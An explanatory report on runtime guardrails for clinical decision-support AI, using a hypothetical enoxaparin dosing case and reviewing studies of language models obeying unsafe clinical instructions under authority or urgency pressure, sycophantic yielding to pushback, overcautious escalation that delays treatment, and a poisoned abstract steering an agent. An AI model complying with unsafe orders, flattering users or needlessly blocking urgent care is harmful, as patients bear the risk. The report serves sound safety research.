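# Runtime guardrails for clinical decision-support AI

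## What a runtime guardrail is and where it acts

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians information or recommendations to help them make decisions about a particular patient. Examples include a pop-up that warns of a drug allergy, a program that scores the risk of sepsis, and a chatbot that proposes a dose. Many newer systems use machine learning. Developers fit a model to past records, and a hospital then runs it on new patients. *Inference* is the step in which the trained model receives one patient's data and produces an output.

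A runtime guardrail is a control outside the model's training that checks, limits, blocks or redirects the model's inputs, outputs or actions during use. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (Xu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition, which requires a defined trigger, a response, an owner and an audit event, meaning a log entry that someone can inspect later. A permanent banner warning that AI can make mistakes doesn't meet this definition, because nothing triggers it and nothing happens when a clinician ignores it.

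An *action constraint* sets what the system may recommend or do, regardless of the model's output. A *hard stop* blocks the user until the order changes or another person approves it, while a *soft stop* is a warning the user can dismiss. *Abstention* means the system withholds a recommendation because a check has failed or its uncertainty is too high. *Escalation* passes the case to a named person or team with authority to decide, within a set time. An *override* occurs when a clinician rejects a recommendation or dismisses a warning.

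### Scores, advisers and agents

How much a guardrail has to do depends on the kind of system it surrounds. A risk-score model takes a fixed list of inputs and returns a number. A well-known example is the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals deployed. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues, 2026) cites an external validation at a large academic centre in which the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts on 18% of all hospitalisations. Its area under the curve, which measures how well a score ranks sick patients above well ones, was 0.63, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A score like this can be badly wrong, but only about the size of the risk; it cannot propose a drug. Xu and colleagues point out that a model that outputs a probability also does not define which patients it suits or what should happen when it fails.

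A large language model that advises clinicians can produce text about anything. It can summarise a chart correctly and then invent a dose in the next sentence. The clinician can also argue with it or tell it to leave out the caveats. To check a dose written in prose, software first has to find the drug, the number, the unit and the interval, so designers often make the model enter these in separate fields instead.

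An agent is a language model that works in a loop and can call tools, such as a record search or an order-entry system. In *From Guardrails to Compilers*, Zheng, Chua and colleagues describe agents that read health records, retrieve evidence and draft recommendations for cancer case conferences and intensive care. An agent that drafts an order for a clinician to sign is still providing decision support, but one that files the order itself is not, because no clinician has made the decision. Similarly, Abdelqader and colleagues would allow risk alerts and diagnostic suggestions with guardrails, but advise against autonomous prescribing without formal evidence and governance.

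### The enoxaparin request

The rest of this report uses one hypothetical case. In a crowded emergency department, a clinician suspects that a 92 kg patient has a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lung. The scanner is not immediately available, and the kidney test result is still pending. The clinician asks the system for a dose of enoxaparin, an injected blood thinner, and wants the answer now.

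The kidneys clear enoxaparin, so in a patient with failing kidneys the drug accumulates and the risk of bleeding rises. The usual treatment dose is 1 mg per kilogram every 12 hours, which here means 92 mg twice a day. Creatinine clearance is an estimate of how fast the kidneys filter the blood. When it is below 30 mL per minute, the current US label, Sanofi-Aventis' *ENOXAPARIN SODIUM injection, for subcutaneous and intravenous use* (2026), halves the daily total to 1 mg per kilogram once a day. Between 30 and 80 mL per minute, the label recommends no adjustment, only frequent observation for signs of bleeding.

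On the twice-daily schedule, the first injection is 92 mg whatever the kidney test shows, so the result first matters 12 hours later, when the second injection is due. If someone picks the alternative regimen of 1.5 mg per kilogram once a day, the result matters before the first injection. That injection is 138 mg, which is 50% more than a patient with severe kidney impairment should get in a whole day.

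The label's treatment lines cover deep vein thrombosis (a clot in the deep veins), with or without pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lungs), in patients who also take warfarin. They don't cover a suspected pulmonary embolism that no scan has confirmed, so a hospital that builds a rule for such cases on these numbers is making its own clinical decision.

Delaying treatment is also dangerous, because an untreated clot can kill. NICE, the body that writes clinical guidelines for the health service in England, recommends interim anticoagulation when a pulmonary embolism is likely on a standard score and the scan cannot happen immediately. Clinicians should take baseline blood tests, including kidney function, but start treatment without waiting for the results, which they should review within 24 hours. NICE last reviewed the guideline in May 2026, and these recommendations still apply.

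A guardrail that blocked every enoxaparin order until the kidney result came back would therefore enforce a delay that the guideline tells clinicians to avoid. Letting every order through would be no better, because the label rules out the drug in patients with active major bleeding and in those who have had heparin-induced thrombocytopenia, an immune reaction to this class of drug, within the past 100 days. Other checks depend on how urgent treatment is. The label text in PrescriberPoint's *Get your patient on Enoxaparin Sodium* calls for an evaluation for bleeding disorders before the first dose "unless treatment is urgently needed". The dosing and review schedules also differ, so a hospital that relied only on the 24-hour review could give the second full dose before anybody had looked at the kidney test.

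### The path of one request

Between the clinician's question and the injection, the request passes through five steps.

1. **The system reads patient data.** It pulls weight, allergies, current drugs and laboratory results from the electronic record. The kidney result is missing, and a careless interface might fill the gap with last year's value. If it read a weight of 203 pounds as 203 kg, the dose would more than double.
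2. **The model runs.** A language model receives the data together with the clinician's request and the hospital's standing instructions. Harmful compliance can occur here: the model carries out an instruction that is unsafe for the patient.
3. **An output appears.** The clinician sees a number, a paragraph or a draft order, with or without the fact that the kidney test is pending.
4. **The clinician acts.** They accept the recommendation, change it or override it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough scrutiny, bears on this step.
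5. **The record changes.** The order becomes active, a nurse prepares the syringe, and the error, if there is one, leaves the software. Nobody can take back an injection.

An agent adds loops to this path because it may search the record several times or consult a guideline before it proposes anything. Each search brings in new material that could be wrong. Zheng and colleagues cite a stale database entry and a poisoned trial abstract, which an attacker has altered to steer the agent. They recommend treating retrieved text as untrusted input and checking it before later steps can use it.

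### Four places for a control

*SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a working paper on agents in regulated settings, is a useful guide to where checks should sit along this path. Its proposed design, named for state, action space, reward and constraints, has four enforcement points. Besanson tested it on a simulated purchasing task, so it is not clinically proven. The four points translate to a hospital roughly as follows.

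| Enforcement point | When it works | What it can still do | Hospital illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-action gate | Before the system carries out an action | Block the action, or hold it for a person | Refuse a draft order that has no unit |
| Action-time monitor | While the action runs | Interrupt it midway | Halt an agent partway through a batch of orders when the laboratory feed drops out |
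| Post-action auditor | After the action, before the next step | Flag the result and prevent the next action | Find two active blood-thinner orders in the record |
| Escalation router | When one of the other points flags a case | Send it to a person, record the ruling and return control | Page the on-call pharmacist |

Besanson assigns rules to these points by strictness. A hard constraint belongs at the gate, or in the monitor if the action unfolds over time, because an auditor can only find a violation after it has happened. Soft constraints, which the system may break for a declared penalty, can be left to the monitor or the auditor. If a person at the router changes the proposed action, the changed version goes back through the gate. In a hospital, this second check can catch a dose that a pharmacist mistypes while correcting it.

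SARC assumes an agent that acts, so anyone who applies it to decision support has to decide whether the action is showing the recommendation or filing the order. Showing the recommendation can count as an action because it can't be undone once the clinician has seen "92 mg". A careful design puts a gate before each step. The gate before display keeps bad advice from reaching a hurried reader, and the gate before filing can also catch a bad order that the clinician typed without the model's help.

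The gate's position in the software matters as well as its position in time. Besanson ranks four layers by how hard they are to bypass. The prompt is the easiest to bypass, since a rule there is only a sentence that the model reads. A *safety reminder*, a short added instruction to verify or escalate if a request is unsafe, is in this layer. The next layers are the code that coordinates the agent, the tools, and finally controls outside the agent's process. For example, an order-entry system that requires a unit will reject a dose without one, however persuasive the conversation was. Besanson accepts prompt-level rules for low-stakes preferences and for reducing the number of blocked attempts, but never as the only way to enforce a hard constraint.

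Speed should not be a major obstacle to using simple checks in an emergency department. Besanson estimates that checking a value or an identity takes microseconds to a few milliseconds, while a call to a strong language model takes tens of seconds. Besanson advises against using another language model as the check, because it would add a similar delay and bring back the unpredictability the check is meant to limit.

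Human review is slower, and here the purchasing example transfers badly. SARC treats a request as denied if no person answers within the time in which the action could still be undone. For a purchase order that is a sensible default. For the patient with a suspected clot, silence from the pharmacist would become a decision to withhold treatment. A clinical version needs a second clock, for the harm of waiting, and someone has to decide in advance what happens when it runs out. (Queues at the router make the problem worse.)

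Over 50 simulated runs, the SARC system carried out no action that broke a hard constraint when its tests for violations were exact. This follows almost directly from the design, because a perfect test before every action blocks every violation. When Besanson added errors to the tests and the enforcement, the remaining violations increased with those errors. Hospital data contain many missing and outdated values, so the runs with errors are a better guide to what a ward should expect. Besanson states explicitly that the design does not guarantee safety.

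### What training, validation and committees contribute

Runtime guardrails work alongside three older safeguards, and each has a job the others cannot do.

Safety training adjusts the model itself, so that it tends to refuse dangerous requests or mention a missing test. Its advantage is reach. Nobody can write a rule for every way a tired clinician might phrase a question, and a well-trained model may respond sensibly to one that no rule anticipated. What training yields, though, is a tendency. Besanson illustrates the limit with a small calculation. Suppose a shortcut earns a reward *G* when it goes well and a penalty *M* when it causes a violation, which happens with probability *ε*, while the safe action earns nothing. A system that maximises expected reward takes the shortcut whenever

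(1 − *ε*)*G* − *εM* > 0, that is, whenever *ε* < *G*/(*G* + *M*).

With a penalty 999 times the reward, the threshold is one in 1,000, so a shortcut that harms one patient in 2,000 would still increase the expected reward. This argument is limited, because a designer who knew *ε* in advance could choose a penalty large enough to outweigh the reward, and real language models are not perfect maximisers of a single reward. But designers seldom know how rare a rare harm is. A gate that forbids the action doesn't require that estimate, although it must be able to recognise the action.

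Validation before release measures how often the model is right and for which patients, which no guardrail can do. A dose limit, for example, would not have helped the two-thirds of sepsis patients whom the Epic model missed, because a missed case leaves the limit nothing to check. But validation describes groups of past patients, so it cannot show that a particular patient's kidney result is missing tonight. Its results also become outdated through *drift*, a change in patients, data or practice that makes a model less accurate than it was when validated.

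A governance committee can decide whether the hospital should use the tool, who answers for it and when to withdraw it. It can also decide how much bleeding risk to accept in the enoxaparin case to avoid delay, a value judgement that software has no standing to make. But the committee is not present when clinicians use the tool. Xu and colleagues observe that governance frameworks cannot themselves block an invalid input or require a review before a high-risk action, and they propose a runtime design to fill that gap. They also state that runtime controls cannot make an unvalidated model safe.

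## How pressure changes what the model recommends

A language model's recommendation depends on the wording of the request as well as on the patient's data. Suppose the clinician in the enoxaparin case adds that the consultant has already approved 138 mg once a day, and tells the system not to mention the kidney test. A model that answers "138 mg" without comment shows harmful compliance, even if it could explain the kidney risk correctly if asked. More medical knowledge might not fix this, because the model may already have the knowledge it needs.

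### The Mount Sinai obedience study

The main evidence on how often this happens comes from Mount Sinai, a hospital system and medical school in New York. The preprint *Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 language models on 601 short cases. Each case contained an unsafe request and four possible responses. Response A complied with the request, B complied in part, C was a safe action, and D was usually a safe action that also brought in someone else. The team counted A and B as harmful.

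Of the 601 cases, 501 were invented vignettes. Two investigators wrote 50 templates, used the language model Claude 4.5 Sonnet to produce variants, and reviewed the results. In one template, someone asks the model to go ahead with a non-emergency procedure without formal consent, "to keep the list on time". In another, radiology reports a critical finding on a head scan, and someone asks the model to skip the required notification and documentation.

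The other 100 cases began with real discharge recommendations from MIMIC-IV, a public database of de-identified hospital records. The investigators kept each original recommendation and added a request that contradicted it. For example, the chart recommends repeat blood tests within a week, and the added request is to reduce workload by discharging the patient without arranging them.

The team ran every case under a control condition and six pressure conditions. The control prompt described the model only as a hospital staff member completing a routine task. The team based the pressure conditions on Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s, in which many volunteers followed orders to give what they believed were painful electric shocks.

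- **Authority:** a senior clinician gives a direct order.
- **Responsibility transfer:** a senior clinician promises to sign for the decision and take the blame.
- **Urgency:** patients are waiting in hallways, and the work has to move now.
- **Threat:** a refusal will go on record and count against the person who refuses.
- **Conformity:** other interns or earlier shifts have already complied.
- **Depersonalisation:** the task is a step in a queue and calls for no judgement about a particular patient.

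The team worded each kind of pressure in three ways. They also compared three safety reminders with no reminder. One reminder cited policy, law and documentation standards, and told the model to halt, verify or escalate if an option conflicted with them. Another told it to pick the option that most reduced immediate risk to the patient and to leave a plan that others could review. The third told it to verify identity, consent, compatibility and monitoring, and to escalate if it could not verify them.

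The study ran each combination of 601 cases, 20 models, 7 conditions, 3 wordings and 4 reminder settings ten times, producing 10,096,800 outputs. The total is large because the study reused a fairly small set of cases many times.

The models made a harmful choice in 16.6% of outputs without a reminder and 10.1% with one. The rate fell from 10.6% to 7.2% in the vignettes and from 46.6% to 24.5% in the discharge cases, so the overall rates depend heavily on the mix of cases. Weighting the two sets equally would have given about 29% without a reminder and 16% with one. None of these rates estimates how often a model in a hospital would give harmful advice, because every case in the study contained an unsafe request, while most requests on a ward are safe.

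*Communications Medicine* published the peer-reviewed version on 26 September 2026. Market Business News reports the same overall rates from that version and adds that the reminders reduced harmful choices in 19 of the 20 models. The published paper calls the work a proof of concept and states that it does not estimate clinical risk in deployed systems.

Market Business News also reports that the model gave the same response category all ten times in 80.4% of the matched groups of ten runs. In the remaining groups, at least one run differed, and some groups switched between safe and harmful answers. A hospital that tests a dangerous request once and gets a safe answer therefore cannot assume that the next clinician will get one too. Consistency also doesn't prove safety, since a model that gives a harmful answer in all ten runs is perfectly consistent.

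Omar and colleagues describe testing a mixture of proprietary, open-source and medically tuned models, but Market Business News calls the models open-weight, meaning that anyone can obtain and run them. Given this discrepancy, the results may not apply to a hospital that uses a closed commercial model. The preprint appeared in March 2026, and newer models may behave differently.

### Time pressure in the Mount Sinai results

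Omar and colleagues report that harmful compliance was highest in the authority condition and lowest in the control condition. Their overall figures for each condition count only response A, but the supplement, *LLMs Can Do Medical Harm*, gives the full counts. Adding responses A and B produces the following rates of harmful choices.

| Condition | Vignettes, no reminder | Vignettes, reminder | Discharge cases, no reminder | Discharge cases, reminder |
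|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 9.6% | 6.6% | 48.6% | 22.0% |
| Depersonalisation | 9.9% | 6.9% | 45.3% | 24.6% |
| Responsibility transfer | 10.5% | 7.1% | 48.7% | 26.2% |
| Threat | 10.7% | 7.3% | 46.7% | 25.3% |
| Conformity | 10.8% | 7.3% | 44.4% | 24.0% |
| Urgency | 10.8% | 7.4% | 44.7% | 23.5% |
| Authority | 11.5% | 7.5% | 48.0% | 26.2% |

Across all cases without a reminder, the rate was 16.1% in the control condition, 16.4% under urgency and 17.6% under authority. Urgency added about 0.3 percentage points and authority about 1.5. Both effects are much smaller than the 6.5-point reduction from a reminder.

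In the discharge cases, the control condition had the lowest rate only with a reminder. Without one, its rate was almost the highest, nearly four points above the rate for urgency. Omar and colleagues write that the control condition had the lowest rate in these cases and that the conditions kept the same order in both sets of cases. Both claims are wrong for the runs without a reminder, and the preprint's ranking omits urgency.

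The control condition already contained a lot of time pressure, so these numbers don't show that time pressure is harmless. In seven of the nine sample cases in the supplement, the unsafe request comes with a reason related to time, workload or capacity, such as saving radiology slots. Those reasons stayed in the case under every condition. The urgency condition therefore measured the effect of also telling the model that the department is full, in a prompt that already asks for a shortcut. To measure the effect of time pressure itself, researchers would have to run the same unsafe requests with those reasons removed.

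The pressure was also only in the wording, because the models in the experiment had no real deadline. A crowded department also affects the clinician, who may type a shorter question and accept a wrong answer without checking it.

The preprint's confidence intervals are also a reason for some caution. They are very narrow, often a tenth of a percentage point either side, because they are calculated as if each of the ten million outputs were an independent observation. But the outputs come from 50 templates and 100 discharge notes, and repeated runs usually agree. A difference of 0.3 percentage points could easily disappear with a different set of cases.

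*Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk*, a paper on rule-based supervision of clinical language models, wrongly cites the study as evidence that social pressure raises harmful decisions from 9.6% to 16%. In the preprint, both numbers come from the authority condition, 9.6% with a reminder and 16% without one, and both exclude response B. Harmful decisions rose from 16.1% in the control condition to 17.6% in the authority condition.

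The unsafe request itself accounts for most of the harm, so filtering out pressured language, such as "urgent" or "the consultant said so", would prevent little of it. In the prompts without a reminder, removing every added pressure cue would have lowered the harmful rate only from 16.6% to 16.1%. A check on the proposed action, such as whether the dose needs a kidney result that is still missing, doesn't depend on how the clinician worded the request.

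Two features of the scoring make the absolute rates hard to interpret. The harmful responses always came first, as A and B, so any position bias in a model would have changed the measured rate. Position bias could not easily explain why the rate dropped with a reminder, because the order stayed the same. The scoring also gave every harmful choice equal weight, so leaving laxative advice out of a discharge plan counted as much as carrying out a procedure without consent.

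### Why a model complies

Omar and colleagues suggest that the models yield because developers have optimised them to do what the user wants. After a model learns to predict text, developers train it further on judgements about which answers are better, which makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. If the people or programs making these judgements usually favour answers that do what the user asked, the model learns to comply. An unsafe order from a senior doctor looks much like the ordinary instructions the model was trained to follow, so the model will probably follow it too unless its training included enough orders that it should refuse.

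*ClinAuth*, a benchmark of deference in medical language models, names two training methods that can encourage sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Direct Preference Optimization trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Group Relative Policy Optimization has the model produce several answers to one question, scores them, and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Both methods reinforce the answers rated higher in training, so they can teach caution as well as compliance.

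The same benchmark describes a failure called clinical omission bias, in which a model lets a harmful decision pass in silence to avoid conflict or a penalty. This might help to explain why the discharge cases went so badly. Complying with those requests mostly meant leaving something undone, such as a referral or a scan, whereas many of the vignettes named an obvious violation. Omar and colleagues offer a different explanation, that real clinical text is ambiguous and makes an unsafe instruction look routine. Their experiment can't separate the two, because the discharge cases differed from the vignettes in both respects. (The investigators also wrote the unsafe request in each discharge case themselves, so only the original recommendation was real clinical text.)

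The Mount Sinai team also did not test the training explanation directly, which would require comparing the same model before and after the further training. A study of drug names comes closer, because the researchers first established what the models knew. Chen and colleagues published it in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, and Mass General Brigham's *Large Language Models Prioritize Helpfulness Over Accuracy in Medical Contexts* summarises it. The researchers tested three GPT models from OpenAI and two Llama models from Meta. They confirmed that the models could always match a brand-name drug to its generic equivalent, and then gave each model 50 requests that made no sense to anyone with that knowledge. One prompt claimed that Tylenol had new side effects and asked for a note telling people to take acetaminophen instead, which is the same drug.

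The models wrote such notes even though they had the knowledge to reject the request. Fine-tuning, or further training, on how to handle these requests then raised the rejection rate to 99–100%. The result supports the view that training shapes compliance and that the problem is not inherent to language models.

The drug-name study is a narrow test, though. All its requests depended on one kind of mistake, which the model could find in the drug names. The fault in an enoxaparin request may lie in a laboratory result that nobody has yet, so a model could learn to reject every false drug swap and still miss it. Refusing also does very little harm in the drug-name study, because nobody needs a misleading note about Tylenol. Mass General Brigham quotes a comment that healthcare needs more emphasis on harmlessness, even if that makes models less helpful. That is sensible advice for misinformation,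 but an unhelpful answer can harm a patient with a suspected clot in the lung.

In *When Correct Beliefs Collapse*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested nine leading language models in clinical dialogues where the pressure grew from turn to turn. This is closer to a clinician arguing with the system than the Mount Sinai design, which applied pressure once and then asked for a multiple-choice answer. Models could start with the correct diagnosis and then abandon it, and their medical knowledge poorly predicted how well they held out. A hospital therefore cannot use a model's score on a medical exam to predict whether the model will stand by a correct warning about enoxaparin after the third objection.

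### Urgent patients and busy departments

The word "urgent" can describe the patient's condition or the department's workload, and the two should affect a recommendation differently. If the patient may deteriorate within the hour, the best treatment may change, and it can be right to act before a test comes back. A full waiting room does not change how fast the patient's kidneys clear a drug. The Mount Sinai urgency prompts described workload in terms of backlogs and stalled patient flow, and the team wrote all the pressure prompts to add no new clinical facts.

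Models can respond more cautiously when the patient's need is urgent. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, a 2026 study of language models, found that models added more explicit disclaimers and stronger referrals as queries became more urgent, though the models differed from one another. The study did not establish whether this protects patients. According to the study, cautious referrals may prevent unsafe self-care but may also send too many people to health services.

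That study concerns members of the public who ask whether they need care, so it provides little evidence about a doctor who is already treating the patient. A chatbot can tell someone at home to go to an emergency department, but the clinician in the enoxaparin case is already in one, so a stronger warning to seek help would be useless.

Both kinds of urgency are present in that case. NICE advises starting treatment before the blood results arrive because of the danger to the patient, and that advice would apply equally on a quiet night. A clinician who types "need this now" could mean either kind, and the model can't tell which from the tone. A safer system would look for the facts that make treatment urgent, such as the clinician's estimate of how likely a clot is and whether a scan is available, and give no weight to the word "urgent" on its own.

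The Mount Sinai scoring did not test for excessive caution. In every case the correct answer was to follow the safe procedure, decline the request or involve someone else. A model that chose D every time would have achieved a perfect score. In the enoxaparin case, such a model might delay the first injection until someone answered the pager. To detect excessive caution, a test needs some cases in which the clinician is right to hurry and waiting is harmful.

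### The safety reminder as a guardrail

A safety reminder takes almost no effort to add, and it can cover requests that no rule was written for. In the Mount Sinai study, it reduced harmful choices by about 39% overall and by about 47% in the discharge cases. Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* describes an earlier study from the same group, in which a made-up medical detail in a prompt could lead chatbots to a confident but wrong answer. Adding a one-line caution cut those errors nearly in half.

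The reminders had a drawback that isn't visible in the headline figures. According to the supplement's counts, the share of D responses rose from 25.8% without a reminder to 38.7% with one, an increase of 12.9 points, or about twice the fall in harmful choices. The rest of the increase came from models switching from response C, the safe action that usually needed nobody else. In the vignettes, D responses rose by the same amount but harmful choices fell by only 3.4 points, so the reminder mostly replaced one safe answer with another. On a real ward, many of those D responses would have taken up a pharmacist's or senior doctor's time.

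The team also put the reminder in a favourable position, after the pressure and just before the answer options, so it was the last instruction the model read. In a hospital product, a reminder would more likely be among the standing instructions at the start, followed by a long patient record and several rounds of conversation. No one in the experiment challenged the reminder either, whereas a real clinician could tell the model to stop repeating the safety advice.

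The reminder's wording matters in the enoxaparin case, but the published tables combine the results for all three reminders, so they don't show which worked best. An instruction to halt at any policy conflict could delay the first injection if local policy requires a kidney result. The version about immediate risk fits better, because a missed clot is an immediate risk and the reviewable plan could include checking the kidney result before the second dose. This judgement is based on the wording, so a hospital would still have to test the reminder on its own model.

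The deeper weakness is that the reminder relies on the model it is supposed to restrain. The model can fail to identify a request as unsafe, to apply the reminder, or to follow it over the clinician's instruction. In the Mount Sinai study, the reminder lowered harm overall, but harm in the authority condition stayed about 1.5 points above the control condition with or without it. One of the 20 models showed no improvement with the reminder.

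Telling a model to verify something doesn't give it the means to do so. *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk* cites work by Klang and colleagues in which six language models made 1.2 million calls to tools in electronic health records and frequently failed to detect that the patient's identity did not match. A reminder to check identity would help only if the model could detect a mismatch. In the enoxaparin case, a reminder can prompt the model to mention the kidney test, but the result has to come from the laboratory.

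Under Xu and colleagues' stricter definition, a safety reminder alone is not a runtime guardrail, because it has no trigger and leaves no record when the model fails to follow it. The evidence better fits Besanson's more limited use for prompt rules, which is to reduce the number of attempts that a harder control has to block. Given 1,000 unsafe requests like those in the discharge cases, the model would comply with about 466 without a reminder and about 245 with one. If an independent check behind the model caught 95% of those, about 23 harmful recommendations would get through without the reminder and 12 with it. The 95% is an assumption, and the check would have to recognise omissions, such as an unbooked follow-up visit, which is harder than rejecting a dose above a limit.

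## How pressure changes what the clinician accepts

The ethical case for many clinical AI systems rests on the promise that a clinician will review the output before anyone acts on it. When a model complies with an unsafe request and no automatic check stops the answer, that review is the last chance to catch it before it affects the patient. But a click on "accept" proves only that the recommendation was on the screen, not that the clinician checked it.

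### What a review requires

To review a recommendation, a clinician needs time, information that doesn't come from the system, the skill to spot an error, and the authority to reject it. Time pressure can reduce all four.

Suppose the system in the enoxaparin case proposes 138 mg once a day and leaves out the kidney test. To catch the problem, the clinician has to open the laboratory results, notice that the test is pending, and know that on this regimen the result matters before the first injection. That might take two minutes on a quiet shift. In a crowded department, the clinician may read only the recommendation screen, and so review the dose with the same incomplete data the model used.

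Clinicians in a hurry are more likely to accept a number that looks about right than to work out the dose, even though they still know the pharmacology. Pressure can also make it harder for them to use their authority to object. A junior doctor who hears that the consultant has approved 138 mg is free to object, but would have to find the consultant while other patients wait.

*Operational Ethics in the Cardiovascular Intensive Care Unit* (Vicent, Salguero-Bodes and colleagues, 2026) describes how time pressure affects ethical decisions in cardiac intensive care. Clinicians often have minutes to act, while blood pressures, oxygen levels and laboratory values keep changing. Ethical deliberation is slower because it involves talking to the family, consulting colleagues and reconsidering the prognosis. As a result, it often happens during emergency treatment, although ideally it should come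 first.

One example of what Vicent and colleagues call technological momentum is ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Preparing the machine already commits the team to using it, practically and psychologically. Once it is running, the question changes from whether to start to when to stop. Vicent and colleagues also warn that a numerical output can look objective, and that clinicians can give it too much weight when time is short, although the treating team remains responsible for the decision.

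The article is a narrative review, so it explains how judgement can erode but doesn't measure how often this happens. One practice it discusses is the time-limited trial, in which the team agrees on goals, a deadline and stopping criteria before starting treatment. The second dose in the twice-daily enoxaparin schedule gives the team a similar opportunity to reconsider.

### Pathologists with a ten-second timer

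Automation bias can produce errors of omission, where the clinician misses a problem because the system didn't flag it, and errors of commission, where the clinician follows wrong advice. Most experiments measure errors of commission, because researchers can plant wrong advice and count how many people accept it.

Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, asked 28 people who work in pathology, 25 of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The percentage matters because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample has too few tumour cells. Each participant first worked alone and then, after a two-week break, saw the same images with an AI estimate. The AI estimates came from a real model that was highly accurate on about half the images.

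For half the images in each round, a ten-second countdown ran on the screen, and the image blurred when three-quarters of the time had gone. Participants could still submit an answer after the countdown ended. The researchers measured reliance by comparing the initial estimate *I*, the AI's advice *A* and the final estimate *F*:

reliance = |*F* − *I*| / (|*F* − *A*| + |*F* − *I*|)

A score of 0 means the participant kept their initial estimate, and 1 means they adopted the advice. If the final estimate lies between the initial estimate and the advice, the score is the fraction of the distance the participant moved toward the advice.

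Average reliance on the AI rose slightly, from 0.49 without the ten-second timer to 0.55 with it (p = 0.005). For example, if a pathologist first estimated 20% and the AI advised 40%, the final estimate would be 29.8% at the lower reliance score and 31% at the higher one.

Even this small effect may partly reflect how reliance was measured. The formula counts any change between rounds as reliance, including a move away from the advice. Hurried estimates probably vary more, so the timer could raise the score without making anyone trust the AI more. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) partly addressed this with a regression that weights the initial estimate and the advice separately. The weight on the advice increased under time pressure, but participants' initial estimates still counted slightly more.

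The 2026 analysis also found that more experienced participants relied less on the AI, while those who felt more confident during the AI-assisted round relied on it more. A hospital therefore shouldn't treat a reviewer's confidence as evidence of an independent check. The 2024 data also support this. Participants' average confidence was 3.87 out of 5 when the AI's error resembled their own, compared with 3.24 when its advice was further from their first estimate.

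Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, used the same experiment to count how often participants switched from a correct unaided estimate to a wrong one after seeing wrong AI advice. They called an estimate correct if it fell on the right side of 25% tumour cells, the minimum for one kind of DNA sequencing. Participants made this switch in 38 of the 560 AI-assisted estimates, or about 7%. The count was the same with and without the timer, at 19 of 280 estimates each.

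In those cases, the estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points under time pressure and 19.4 without it. But each average comes from only 19 cases that varied widely, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The 560 estimates behind the 7% include many for which the advice was right, so the 7% doesn't measure how often pathologists accept wrong advice. And because everyone had AI help in the second round, some of the 38 switches may reflect ordinary inconsistency in judging the same image twice.

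Participants switched sides of the 25% threshold to follow the AI 67 times; 29 of those switches corrected a mistake and 38 introduced one. The AI did reduce average error, however. With the timer running, participants were off by 15.3 points alone and 12.2 points with the AI, compared with 13.6 points alone without a timer. Practice from the first round may explain part of the improvement. Relying more on the AI under pressure can be reasonable if its advice is usually good, but it leaves less protection when the advice is bad.

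A countdown for each image is also an artificial kind of pressure. Pathologists normally have a pile of specimens and can decide which ones to spend more time on. Rosbach and colleagues cite one earlier study outside pathology in which time pressure increased dependence on automation and another in which it reduced it, so the evidence doesn't support a general rule that hurried people defer to machines.

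### Physicians who received wrong advice

Clinicians can accept wrong advice even without a countdown. The randomised trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of AI training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside the usual references.

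Half the physicians received the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Blinded reviewers scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% in the error-free group and 73.3% in the other. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the other.

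The second group's averages include three cases with correct advice. If the physicians did as well on those as the error-free group did, they averaged about 62% on the three cases with flawed advice. Their training did not prevent this drop, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether training made the drop smaller.

This may be the ordinary effect of wrong information rather than automation bias. A physician who received a mislabelled blood result or a mistaken opinion from a colleague would also do worse, and the trial had no group that received the same errors from a human adviser. It also had no group that worked without advice, so it can't show whether physicians did worse with the flawed recommendations than they would have without AI.

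For the safety of a system that depends on review, however, the name of the effect matters less than the fact that reviewers missed many of the errors they were supposed to catch. The objection matters more when a hospital chooses a remedy. Warnings about automation bias might help if people trust machines too much, but if they reason badly from wrong facts, the hospital needs to give them a quick way to verify those facts.

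The trial also did not test the effect of time pressure, because both groups had the same 75 minutes, or 12.5 minutes a case. It shows that review can fail even when clinicians have more time than an emergency clinician is likely to have.

### A first judgement before the advice

One remedy is to hide the recommendation until the clinician has entered their own answer. The clinician can then compare the two, and a disagreement is a reason to look again. But reaching that first answer takes the time the system was supposed to save.

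*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) tested this with members of the public, who solved logic puzzles about which medicine to give a sick alien. Some saw the AI's recommendation and explanation immediately, and others saw them only after giving a first answer. Other groups had no AI or a mixture of all three arrangements.

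In the first experiment, 159 people worked through four five-minute blocks in which a timer appeared and disappeared. Once people had experienced the timer, their behaviour changed little when it was removed, which made it hard to compare work with and without time pressure. The second experiment therefore assigned 316 people to work either with or without time pressure for the full 20 minutes. Under pressure, people who saw the advice first answered faster than the other groups but followed wrong advice more often. This pattern did not appear without time pressure.

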